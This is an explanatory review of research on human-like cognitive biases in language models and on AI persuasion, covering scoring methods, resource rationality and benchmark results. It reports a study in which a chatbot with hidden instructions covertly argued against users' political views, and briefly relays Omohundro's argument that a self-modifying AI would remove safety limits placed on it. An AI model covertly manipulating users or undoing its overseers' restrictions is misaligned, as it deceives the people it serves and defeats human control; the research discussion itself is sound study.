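# Human-like Biases in General AI and the Persuasive Power of AI over People's Decisions

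## What are cognitive biases and persuasion, and how are they measured?

Cognitive biases are systematic departures of judgement from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or consistent choice. Persuasion is the use of communication to change what people believe, choose or do. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied both in people, and researchers now run the same kinds of experiments with AI systems as the subjects or the persuaders. They want to know whether a general AI, meaning a system that can handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can, would have biases and points of view as a person does, and how much AI systems can influence the people who talk to them. Both questions apply when someone takes advice from a biased AI system.

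### Departures from a standard

Calling a judgement biased requires a standard for what an unbiased one would be. The classic standard, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020) trace through economics and psychology in *Resource-rational analysis*, is that a rational person reasons by the laws of logic, handles uncertainty by the rules of probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. Cognitive biases are the ways people regularly depart from this standard.

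Anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among subjects whose number was 10 and 45% among those whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, so the difference between the groups is evidence of bias, whatever the true percentage was. *Judgment under Uncertainty* attributes errors like this one to heuristics, rules of thumb that take little effort and usually work.

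In the framing effect, people choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

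Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400 of them, so a consistent preference should not reverse when only the description changes. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to judging the heights of two neighbouring mountains, where the one that seems taller should not depend on where the viewer stands. This standard of consistency does not determine which programme is better, since people meet it whether they always take the sure option or always gamble.

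Anchoring and framing have both replicated, unlike some well-known findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) reports on the Many Labs project, in which teams repeated tests of 13 effects on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Ten effects replicated consistently, including anchoring and framing, and the anchoring effect was larger than in the original study. Researchers still dispute whether such effects are errors. Lieder and Griffiths point out that later analyses have challenged the interpretation of many reported biases as irrational. It therefore helps to keep in mind the standard against which each "bias" is judged.

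### Other things called bias

The word "bias" is also used in the term "inductive bias", which means the set of assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Shown the numbers 2, 4, 8, most people continue with 16, although 14 fits just as well if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. A learner with no preference among rules could not continue the series, so having an inductive bias is not itself a mistake, although it may lead to mistakes. Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers also need strong inductive biases to infer a mechanism from limited data, because infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour.

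Bias is also different from random error, or noise. If a bathroom scale reads a little high some days and a little low on others, the error mostly cancels out when you average many readings. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, such as when the scale always reads two kilos too heavy.

Another kind of bias is unfairness towards social groups, which is what many people mean by "AI bias". For example, a system might rate the same job application lower under a woman's name. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (large language models), distinguish gender, ethical and political bias from cognitive bias, which distorts judgement away from rationality. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, separate the two less sharply. They include stereotyping in their test of cognitive biases, but as a separate family with its own scoring.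 The model reads an ambiguous story about people from different groups, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

### How a language model is made

Nearly all of these experiments test language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model predicts each next token in vast amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the actual text more probable. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Instruction tuning therefore trains it further on examples of requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model is trained to predict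 which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Developers of reasoning models add more reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers, so that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies. Because people help produce the text, the instructions and the ratings, Malberg and colleagues thought it likely that models would also acquire human biases.

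### Scoring a bias in a machine

Researchers can't look up the right answer to most practical questions, but they can still test for bias by asking the same question twice with one irrelevant detail changed and comparing the answers. Malberg and colleagues built 30,000 pairs of prompts this way, covering 30 biases in 200 business scenarios. In one anchoring pair, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control prompt, the model chooses an allocation between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten. The treatment prompt is identical except that the choice is preceded by a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers each prompt in a separate session, so neither answer can influence the other.

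The shift between the two answers then becomes a number. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, who drew 30 pairs from the same collection, put each prompt to each model ten times and computed

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average positions of the chosen options under the control and treatment prompts, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction that people show. The score runs from −1 to +1.

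Suppose, for example, that a model picks, on average, option 5 of 11 (a budget of 40%) without the anchor and option 7 (60%) with it. The shift is 2 steps out of a possible 10, so $s$ = +0.20. If the anchor were 10% instead of 87%, people's answers would shift downwards, so $k$ would be −1, and a fall from option 5 to option 3 would also score +0.20.

A framing pair might offer seven options, from a firm choice of the certain programme (1) to a firm choice of the gamble (7). People lean towards the gamble when the prompt counts deaths. A model that averages 4.6 when the prompt counts lives saved and 2.8 when it counts deaths moves towards the certain programme instead, and its score is (2.8 − 4.6) / 6, or −0.30. It is still no more consistent than a model that scores +0.30. Only a score of zero would mean that the wording made no difference. Kraishan therefore uses "bias" for any systematic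 sensitivity to the irrelevant feature, and the sign of the score shows whether that sensitivity follows the human pattern or reverses it.

Averaging signed bias scores can hide bias because opposite shifts cancel out. A model that scores +0.30 on one item and −0.30 on another has a mean of zero, so it is useful to report the size of the shifts as well as their direction. But size alone does not distinguish bias from noise. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that chose options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as expected, but its mean absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 real models.

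Scores from different benchmarks are also not interchangeable. The most common form of Malberg and colleagues' formula divides the shift by the larger of the two answers, so the move from 40% to 60% would count as 0.33 rather than 0.20.

It is harder to establish whether the changed feature is irrelevant. The wheel of fortune was visibly random, but when a colleague asks whether you plan to spend more than 87% of a budget, you might reasonably infer that figures of that order are normal. Some of the shift in your answer could reflect that inference. Huang and colleagues limit their definition to tasks with a computable correct answer, such as a probability calculated with Bayes' rule. This removes the doubt for those tasks, but few everyday decisions have such an answer.

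### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion experiments also change one thing and compare the results, but they test people instead of models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants first rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them either to a persuader, who argued for the position in a text chat, or to a control group. Afterwards, both groups rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for the initial ratings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses the same basic measure.

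Random assignment lets researchers infer that the persuader caused a difference between the groups. If people chose their own chat partner, those open to changing their minds might choose the persuader, and the groups would differ before the conversations began. This design uses an active control group, whose members also talked to a chatbot, but about a neutral, non-political subject. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that agreement rises from 45 to 57 among people who met the persuader, and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The effect is 10 points, because 2 points of the 12-point rise would have occurred anyway, from answering the same question twice or from having a pleasant chat with a machine.

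People who leave a study early can distort the comparison, especially if one kind of conversation drives more of them away. In the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants gave no final answer, and the rate differed between conditions in two of the studies. The researchers recalculated their main comparison under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and the difference stayed in the same direction.

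Researchers report persuasive effects in several units. A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gives one result in three of them. After a single openly persuasive chat about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, opinion had moved towards the side the chatbot argued by

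- 0.49 points on a five-point scale;
- 0.36 standard deviations;
- 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question.

A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. It is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. Dividing a shift in opinion by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the original distribution to above about 64% of it.

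"Percentage point" has two meanings in this research. Hackenburg and colleagues use it for average movement along a 0–100 scale of agreement, so an effect of 10 percentage points on attitudes could happen without anyone changing sides. Velez and colleagues report a 21-point change in the share of people on one side of a line between support and opposition, with neutral answers counted as opposition. The number of people who cross that line depends on how many started near it, so there is no fixed rate for converting one measure into the other.

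Each estimate also has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval. The method used to calculate this range captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

The last distinction is between the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment and the average effect on those who received it. Velez and colleagues gave another group a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, it came up at least once for only 60% of them. The average effect across the whole group, called the intent-to-treat effect, was 0.034 standard deviations. If the instructions had no effect on people for whom the subject never came up, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

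Simply comparing people the arguments reached with people they did not reach would undo the random assignment, because users who ask a chatbot about jobs and money may have had different opinions on basic income to begin with. The average over everyone assigned is the right figure for predicting what would happen if a company altered its chatbot for everyone, while the larger figure is better for judging how strongly the arguments affected people who actually encountered them.

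## Does any general intelligence have to be biased?

Whether a general AI would share people's biases depends on why people have them. If human biases are accidents of evolution, a machine with a different history could be free of them. If they come from thinking with limited time and information, any machine will face some version of the same problem. Researchers have argued for both explanations, mostly before there were capable language models to test.

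### The case for an unbiased machine

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) compares people with minds that run on computers. These would include uploads, which are human brains copied into software, and general AIs that engineers design from scratch, which might not think much like humans. Sotala divides human biases into three classes and considers whether such minds would have them.

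One class of biases comes from limited computation or false assumptions. For example, people tend to replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they may go by its past growth rate and overlook reasons why the growth could stop. A machine with more computing power could check those reasons every time, and a machine able to edit its own shortcuts could replace the bad ones.

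Human-centred biases arise because people model other minds on human ones, even when experimenters tell them not to. Sotala attributes this habit to our ancestors' success having depended on predicting other people, never machines. An AI need not start with this habit, though it might also start without a good model of people.

The last class is socially motivated biases, which are beliefs people hold because they help in dealing with others, whether or not they are true. For example, someone who overrates their own chances may recruit allies more easily. An AI that did not evolve among allies and rivals would lack this reason to deceive itself, but training it to win people's approval could give it a similar one.

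Sotala's evidence that limited computation causes some of these errors is that people who score higher on general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one saw it coming. But everyone studied has a human brain, so this correlation is weak evidence about minds with a different design.

Sotala's argument also depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. If general intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind could be slow and difficult. Today's language models are closer to this hard case, since they contain no line of code for anchoring that an engineer could delete. A mind that can edit itself could also give itself false beliefs. Sotala gives the example of an upload that ends its distress about its friends' deaths by making itself believe they are still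 alive, and may then no longer want to correct the belief.

### Pressure towards consistency

Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* gives a reason why an AI that could change itself would become more consistent. Suppose an AI prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £10 for each move to a flat it prefers. A letting agent could move it from A to C, then to B, then back to A, leaving it in the same flat and £30 poorer. If it had any use for the money, it would do better with a consistent ranking of the flats. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will notice such losses and rewrite themselves to maximise expected utility.

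A similar argument, which Matteo Colombo lists in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, applies to beliefs. Anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will consider a set of bets fair even though it guarantees a loss. For example, a person who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost £1.20 and pay £1 whatever the weather.

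By these arguments, an AI has a motive to remove an inconsistency when the losses it causes outweigh the resources needed to fix it. That would include many framing effects, since a system that reverses its choice when only the wording changes is easy to exploit. Removing these inconsistencies would not make the system accurate. For example, someone who is certain every day that it will rain has consistent beliefs but is wrong on every dry day.

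Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues, in another of the commentaries, count the probabilities needed to reason about a game in which every player has three possible moves. Two players have nine combinations of moves and $n$ players have $3^n$, so twenty players have about 3.5 billion. A computer that could handle ten times as many combinations would cope with only about two more players. Lieder (2017) argues in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that reasoning exactly through one everyday situation with hundreds of variables could take more computations than a person can perform in a lifetime. Faster hardware raises the limit, but exponential growth soon exceeds what any finite machine can compute, so a general AI would have to approximate too.

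### Why every learner needs assumptions

Extra computing power cannot remove a learner's need for an inductive bias. Without one, a learner could not continue the series 2, 4, 8. Tom Mitchell's 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* makes the same point about all learning from examples.

A small example shows why. Suppose a forager sorts mushrooms by three features: a red or brown cap, a ringed or plain stem, and large or small size. That makes eight kinds. A rule labels each kind poisonous or safe, so there are $2^8$, or 256, possible rules. Once the forager knows whether five of the kinds are poisonous, eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. For any untested kind, four of these rules label it poisonous and four label it safe. Learning about a sixth or seventh kind leaves the same even split for those that remain. A forager with no preference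 among the rules can therefore only guess whether an untested kind is poisonous.

To predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, the forager has to assume something, perhaps that a single feature determines it. If that is true, a few examples may be enough to find the rule. If the poison depends on two features together, the forager will repeatedly misjudge the same kinds of mushroom. Mitchell's argument shows that any general AI must have assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect anchoring or overconfidence in particular.

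More data can make up for weaker assumptions. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that engineers often do better by collecting more data than by trying to design good inductive biases. They can also train a system to acquire such biases through metalearning, in which a program learns many small tasks and an outer procedure adjusts its starting point so that it learns each of them faster. Griffiths compares the outer procedure to evolution, which prepared people to learn quickly from little experience. In both cases, the assumptions suit the tasks that shaped them and may fail on others.

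### The cost of thinking

Even with good assumptions, a mind has to decide how long to think. Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic for a situation as the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the expected cost of using it:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] \Big)$$

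The symbols have the following meanings:

- $B$ is the brain, and $H_B$ is the set of heuristics $h$ that it is able to carry out.
- $s_0$ is the starting point, made up of what the person has observed and what they already believe.
- $E$ is the environment, which determines how well a heuristic tends to work.
- $u(\text{result})$ is the value of the judgement or decision that the heuristic produces. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expected value, as in expected utility.
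- $\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)$ is the value of whatever else the mind could have done. It depends on the time $t_h$ that the heuristic takes, the mental resources $\rho$ that it ties up, and the value $\lambda$ of a unit of those resources for a unit of time.

Spending an hour comparing two brands of rice might lead to a slightly better purchase, but most people have better uses for the hour. A quick rule that sometimes picks the wrong rice can score higher on this formula than a careful method that never does. This is the idea behind resource rationality, the view that a good mind makes the best use of limited time and computation. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved the equation already, so people don't have to solve it in their heads. These processes have left people with heuristics that are roughly right for the problems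 they usually meet.

Researchers in artificial intelligence developed this standard for machines before psychologists applied it to people. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better. So the formula also applies to a general AI, with $B$ standing for a computer. The computer may have more methods to choose from and use fewer resources for each operation, but every operation uses some.

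### Anchoring as an example

*Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) used this reasoning to explain why people's estimates stay close to an anchor, and Lieder later extended the model. In the model, a person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to the estimate. The person accepts any change that makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible, with a probability equal to the new estimate's plausibility divided by the old one's. After enough steps, the anchor no longer affects the estimate. But each step takes time, and later steps reduce the anchor's influence less than early ones, so it makes sense to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

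A simplified version shows how large the remaining error should be. Let the anchor be a distance $d$ from the right answer, let each adjustment leave a fraction $g$ of the error, and let each adjustment cost $c$, in the same units as the error. After $n$ adjustments the total cost is

$$C(n) = d\,g^{\,n} + c\,n$$

The total is lowest where one more step would reduce the error by exactly as much as the step costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the error at that point:

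$$d\,g^{\,n} = \frac{c}{\ln(1/g)}$$

Suppose that the anchor is 20 units off and each step removes a fifth of the error, so $d$ = 20 and $g$ = 0.8. If a step costs 1 unit, the formula gives an error of about 4.5 after 6.7 steps. Steps come in whole numbers, and the best whole number is 7. The seventh step reduces the error from 5.2 to 4.2, which is just worth the price. An eighth would reduce it by only 0.8. Making the steps cheaper changes the result as follows:

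| Cost of a step | Best number of steps | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 0.05 |

Each time the cost of a step falls to a tenth, the thinker takes about ten more steps and the error falls to roughly a tenth, but never to zero. If a step cost more than 4 units, even the first adjustment would not be worth making, and the estimate would stay at the anchor.

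The simplified version, in which the bias shrinks by a constant fraction with each adjustment, matches Lieder's model only roughly. In Lieder's model, $(a - x)\,r^t$ is an upper limit on the bias after $t$ adjustments, where $a$ is the anchor, $x$ is the right answer and $r$ is the rate of shrinkage. The model also includes random scatter in the estimates, which the simplified version leaves out. It assumes that people don't know how far off the anchor is, so they settle on a number of adjustments that works well on average. Someone who always made 7 adjustments would be off by 4.2 when the anchor was 20 units away and by 8.4 when it was 40 units away. This agrees with experiments in which more distant anchors produced larger errors, at least up to a point.

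Many other methods that improve an answer step by step have the same diminishing returns, including gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks. A general AI that used such methods would have good reason to stop early and accept some error. Whether that error was anchoring would depend on where the AI started. The model explains why people adjust too little from an anchor, but a machine could ignore the number in the question and start elsewhere, or already know the answer. Lieder cites an experiment in which the anchor did not affect people who knew a lot about the quantity.

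### Do people adjust more when it pays?

If anchoring reflects a trade-off between time and accuracy, people should adjust further from the anchor when errors are penalized more heavily, and less far when slowness is penalized more heavily. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with a game about buses. Participants saw a timetable, ten past departure times and the time a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when the passenger would leave. Each prediction earned up to 100 points, worth one cent in the first experiment. Participants lost 30 points for every second they took in some rounds, 10 points for every unit of error in others, and faced both penalties or neither in the rest.

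In the first experiment, the researchers gave no anchor and inferred each person's starting guess from the pattern of their predictions. In the second, participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a suggested time, which was either early or late. Their predictions were on average about two minutes later when the suggested time was late than when it was early. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers analysed 24 participants in the first experiment and 43 in the second. The table shows how far participants moved from the starting guess towards the actual departure time, as a share of the distance between the two.

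| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Own starting guess, time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Own starting guess, time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Suggested time, time free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Suggested time, time costly | 24.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly, as the theory predicts. The differences between conditions are better evidence than the percentages, because the computer drew each actual departure time at random from a range of possible delays, so even a perfect forecaster could not have adjusted the whole distance. Lieder and colleagues point out that they tested only two levels of each cost. People may fine-tune their effort or simply switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

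The result seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect of the wheel of fortune. Lieder describes later experiments that may explain the difference, in which payment led people to adjust further only if they knew which direction to adjust. Someone with no idea how many African countries belong to the United Nations may think harder and move their estimate up and down without getting closer to the answer. Extra computation would likewise help an AI only if it had relevant knowledge to apply.

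### Objections to resource rationality

In another commentary, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argue that people often make bad trades between effort and accuracy. Lieder and Griffiths allow that people may have careless beliefs about subjects that hardly affect their lives, such as astronomy, but Davis and Marcus reply that this cannot explain drunk driving, or the hundreds of people who have died taking selfies. They also doubt that human memory is as good as brains permit. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Ordinary people can learn techniques that greatly improve recall, so the brain's structure does not set the usual limits.

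Critics also worry that the theory could explain anything. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that Lieder and Griffiths use one limit to explain decisions, another for memory and another for language, with no rule about what may count as a limit. A researcher who finds an odd behaviour can then look for a limit that would make it optimal. Julia Haas and Colin Klein add that mental processes compete for shared resources. Remembering a three-digit number is easy, but not while doing mental arithmetic, and nobody could predict that by studying either task alone.

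Lieder and Griffiths accept part of this. They say researchers should measure people's limits independently, for instance with tests of memory span, and judge a model by its predictions about behaviour it was not built to fit. They also cite work on planning in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time spent. That is good performance, but people may still make errors that limited resources do not explain.

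If Davis and Marcus are right that many human failings are accidents of evolution, engineers have no reason to reproduce them in machines, and Sotala's optimism looks better founded. To the extent that Lieder and Griffiths are right, however, even a well-designed AI would have biases of the same general kind, though they would shrink as more computation became available.

Scholars also disagree about what "bias" should mean. Lieder and Griffiths suggest reserving the term for departures from resource rationality. By that definition, the thinker who stops 4.2 units short of the truth is not biased, and a general AI could in principle be free of bias. By the older standard of logic and probability, any AI that has to approximate is likely to be biased somewhere. Christopher Kalbach objects that the new definition is too permissive, since a careless belief that the stars are fireflies takes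 no effort and may do no harm. Colombo asks why anyone ought to follow the new standard, and how far a person may fall short of it before we call them irrational. An error of 4.2 units still affects the decisions of people who rely on an AI's estimate, whether or not the AI was right to stop there.

### Other limits, other biases

Machines need not have the same limits as humans. Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to limited time, computation and communication, and argues that AI systems without these limits should think differently.

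A person has well under a million hours to learn in a lifetime, and people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. We therefore rely on strong assumptions and generalise from a few cases. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. A learner with that much data has less need for such assumptions, at least on subjects the data cover well.

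People also have one brain each, with a fixed capacity, so they break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take about 50 moves. They use routines that fit in a short booklet and work toward intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Computers have found solutions of at most 20 moves from any position, but these solutions fill a huge table and have little structure that a person could learn. Go experts have described some moves by AI programs as alien because they could not see what goal the moves served. According to Griffiths, such programs choose a move because it slightly improves their chances many turns later, and they don't need intermediate goals.

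Finally, engineers can copy a trained AI exactly, whereas people have to pass on what they know through language, teaching and institutions. A copy does not have to learn everything again, but it has the same biases as the original. A thousand copies of one model would tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their answers would not reduce the error the way averaging the answers of a thousand people can.

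Griffiths expects some machines to resemble people. A space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth would have to learn from few observations, decide quickly and act alone. Systems that work closely with people may also need to learn from few examples, because their users will expect it. So the same AI could have human-like biases when it has little time or data, and different ones when it has plenty of both.

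### Three routes to general AI

How many human biases a general AI has would also depend on how its makers built it. The simplest case is an upload, which is a copy of a human mind. If the copy works, it starts with all three of Sotala's classes of bias. Running it on a faster computer would give it more time to think about each question, which could weaken biases such as anchoring, but speed alone would not stop it from using its own mind as a model for others or from flattering itself. To stop doing either, it would have to change its own workings, which may be difficult if nobody fully understands the brain it came from.

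A second route is to build a program around a theory of how people think. Psychologists have developed such programs, called cognitive architectures, to simulate human performance. In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Cvetomir Dimov describes one of the best developed, ACT-R, which has accounted for behaviour in hundreds of tasks, including language learning and driving. Its memory is based on the theory that the chance of needing a memory depends on how often and how recently it has come up. A general AI built this way would probably share people's tendency to give too much weight to familiar and recent examples. It would be less likely to have socially motivated biases, because ACT-R has no theory of emotion. Soar, another long-running architecture, is designed more for general problem-solving than for matching human data, so its designers have less reason to keep a human limit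 that hinders performance. Engineers can see and relax the limits they have built into either program.

Learning from human text reverses this pattern. A language model has neither a human brain nor a human lifespan, but it learns to predict what people write, which includes biased judgements as well as sound ones. It could pick up biases from all three classes as patterns in language, without the limits or social pressures that caused them in people. In that case, more computation would not necessarily weaken them, which would fit the finding that longer reasoning did not reduce bias in the language models tested so far. A system that learned only from its own experience, as some Go programs have, would be the least likely to share human biases, but it would still need assumptions and have to stop thinking at some point.

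### Adding human limits on purpose

In *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy propose deliberately giving a general AI some human limits. "Artificial stupidity" means restricting a system so that its ability at a task matches a person's. They survey the limits of human thought and recommend which ones designers should build in, including limits on computing power and memory. These limits are meant to make the AI safer, since people should find it easier to control a system that cannot far outperform them.

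The arguments about resource rationality suggest that such limits would make a machine stop thinking sooner and make larger errors, because each step would use up more of its computing power. To get human-like errors, designers would have to copy human methods as well as the limits, because a slow machine that uses other methods will make different mistakes. If Omohundro is right, an AI that could modify itself would have a reason to remove any restriction that kept it from its goals, so the limits would protect people only if the AI could not undo them. The added errors could also end up in the decisions of anyone who used the system as an adviser.

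## Which human biases do language models show, and do better models lose them?

Newer language models make far fewer mistakes than older ones on problems with a calculable answer, such as finding the probability that a patient with a positive test is ill. When a question has no calculable answer, such as how large a budget should be, irrelevant details still affect their answers, though not always in the same direction as people's. The evidence comes from just over four years of testing, which began with a few famous puzzles.

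### The first tests

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 some of the questions that psychologists had used to find biases in people. One was the Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely. Many people choose it anyway, and so did GPT-3. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

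When asked whether a large or a small hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys, people tend to say there is no difference. GPT-3 made the same mistake. The small hospital has more such days, because small samples vary more. Ten coin tosses give seven or more heads about 17% of the time, but a thousand tosses almost never give more than 600.

GPT-3 did better than people on a third puzzle. Suppose that 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and that a witness who is right 80% of the time says the taxi in an accident was blue. Many people would put the chance that it was blue near 80%, neglecting the base rate, which is the share of taxis that are blue. The right figure is about 41%, because there are so many green taxis for the witness to mistake for blue ones. GPT-3 took the base rate into account and came close to the right answer.

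Asking a model a question once gives little evidence, so later researchers repeated their questions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), Suri, Slater and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, a version of the Linda problem 20 times. In 18 trials it judged a woman more likely to be "an artist who likes to read" than "an artist", while 10 of 20 people did so. They also asked it to choose between two phones. One was cheaper and experts rated it higher, but it came with an off-putting anecdote. ChatGPT chose the other phone every time, as did 14 of 20 people.

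In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski found that ChatGPT had largely stopped making a different kind of error, the intuitive but wrong answer to a puzzle (recounted in Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026). For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, the ball seems to cost 10p but actually costs 5p. Earlier GPT models often gave the intuitive answer. So by 2023 a single model could avoid one kind of intuitive error and still make another more often than people did.

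### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues replaced the famous puzzles with newly written business scenarios. They tested 20 models from eight developers, with 1 billion to more than 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Averaged over the models, 24 of the 30 biases went in the same direction as in humans, though many of the scores were close to zero. The average score was +0.41 for framing, which was positive in every model, and +0.39 for anchoring, which was positive in all but one.

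The models showed strongly the opposite of two human biases. People tend to stick with the way things are, and they tend to sell investments that have gained while keeping those that have lost. The models preferred change on both tests, with average scores of −0.42 and −0.69, respectively.

Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's bias and its size or capability. The average bias score, regardless of direction, was 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Among the Llama 3.1 models, it was 0.36 for the smallest, 0.40 for the middle one and 0.37 for the largest. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, had the lowest average score, 0.30, but it failed to choose an option in a third of its tests.

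GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also filled in the details of the scenarios, which could have given it an advantage. The researchers checked 300 of the 30,000 tests by hand and found flaws in three, so badly written questions are unlikely to explain the results.

### Preferences and beliefs

An average over many biases can hide opposite trends. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs and found that the two trended in opposite directions.

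In a preference question, the subject knows all the probabilities and only has to choose. Suppose you have been given $1,000 and can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. Now suppose you were given $2,000 but must either hand back $500 or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people toss the coin. Yet in both cases the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the coin leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cared only about the final amounts would choose the same way both times.

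A belief question asks what is true or what will happen. In one of these tasks, the model sees 40 past values of a quantity and forecasts the next two. A simple rule generates the values:

$$x_t = \mu + \rho\,x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the value at step $t$, $\mu$ is a constant, $\epsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\rho$ sets how much of one value carries over to the next. Suppose the long-run average is 100 and $\rho$ is 0.5. After a value of 120, the best forecast is 110. A forecaster who thinks $\rho$ is 0.8 will forecast 116. People make this kind of mistake, expecting highs and lows to last longer than they do. The smaller models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made it too, but the forecasts of their larger counterparts were close to the true pattern.

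Bini and colleagues put six preference questions and ten belief questions to models from four companies, comparing an older model with a small and a large version of a newer one. Two of the families show the contrast clearly:

| | Older model | Newer, small | Newer, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: human-like answers to 6 preference questions | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini: rational answers to 10 belief questions | 2 | 5 | 10 |

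As models improved, their beliefs became more accurate, but their choices became more like people's. The result also held in an investment task, where larger models, like people, put more money into stocks whose price charts had a striking shape.

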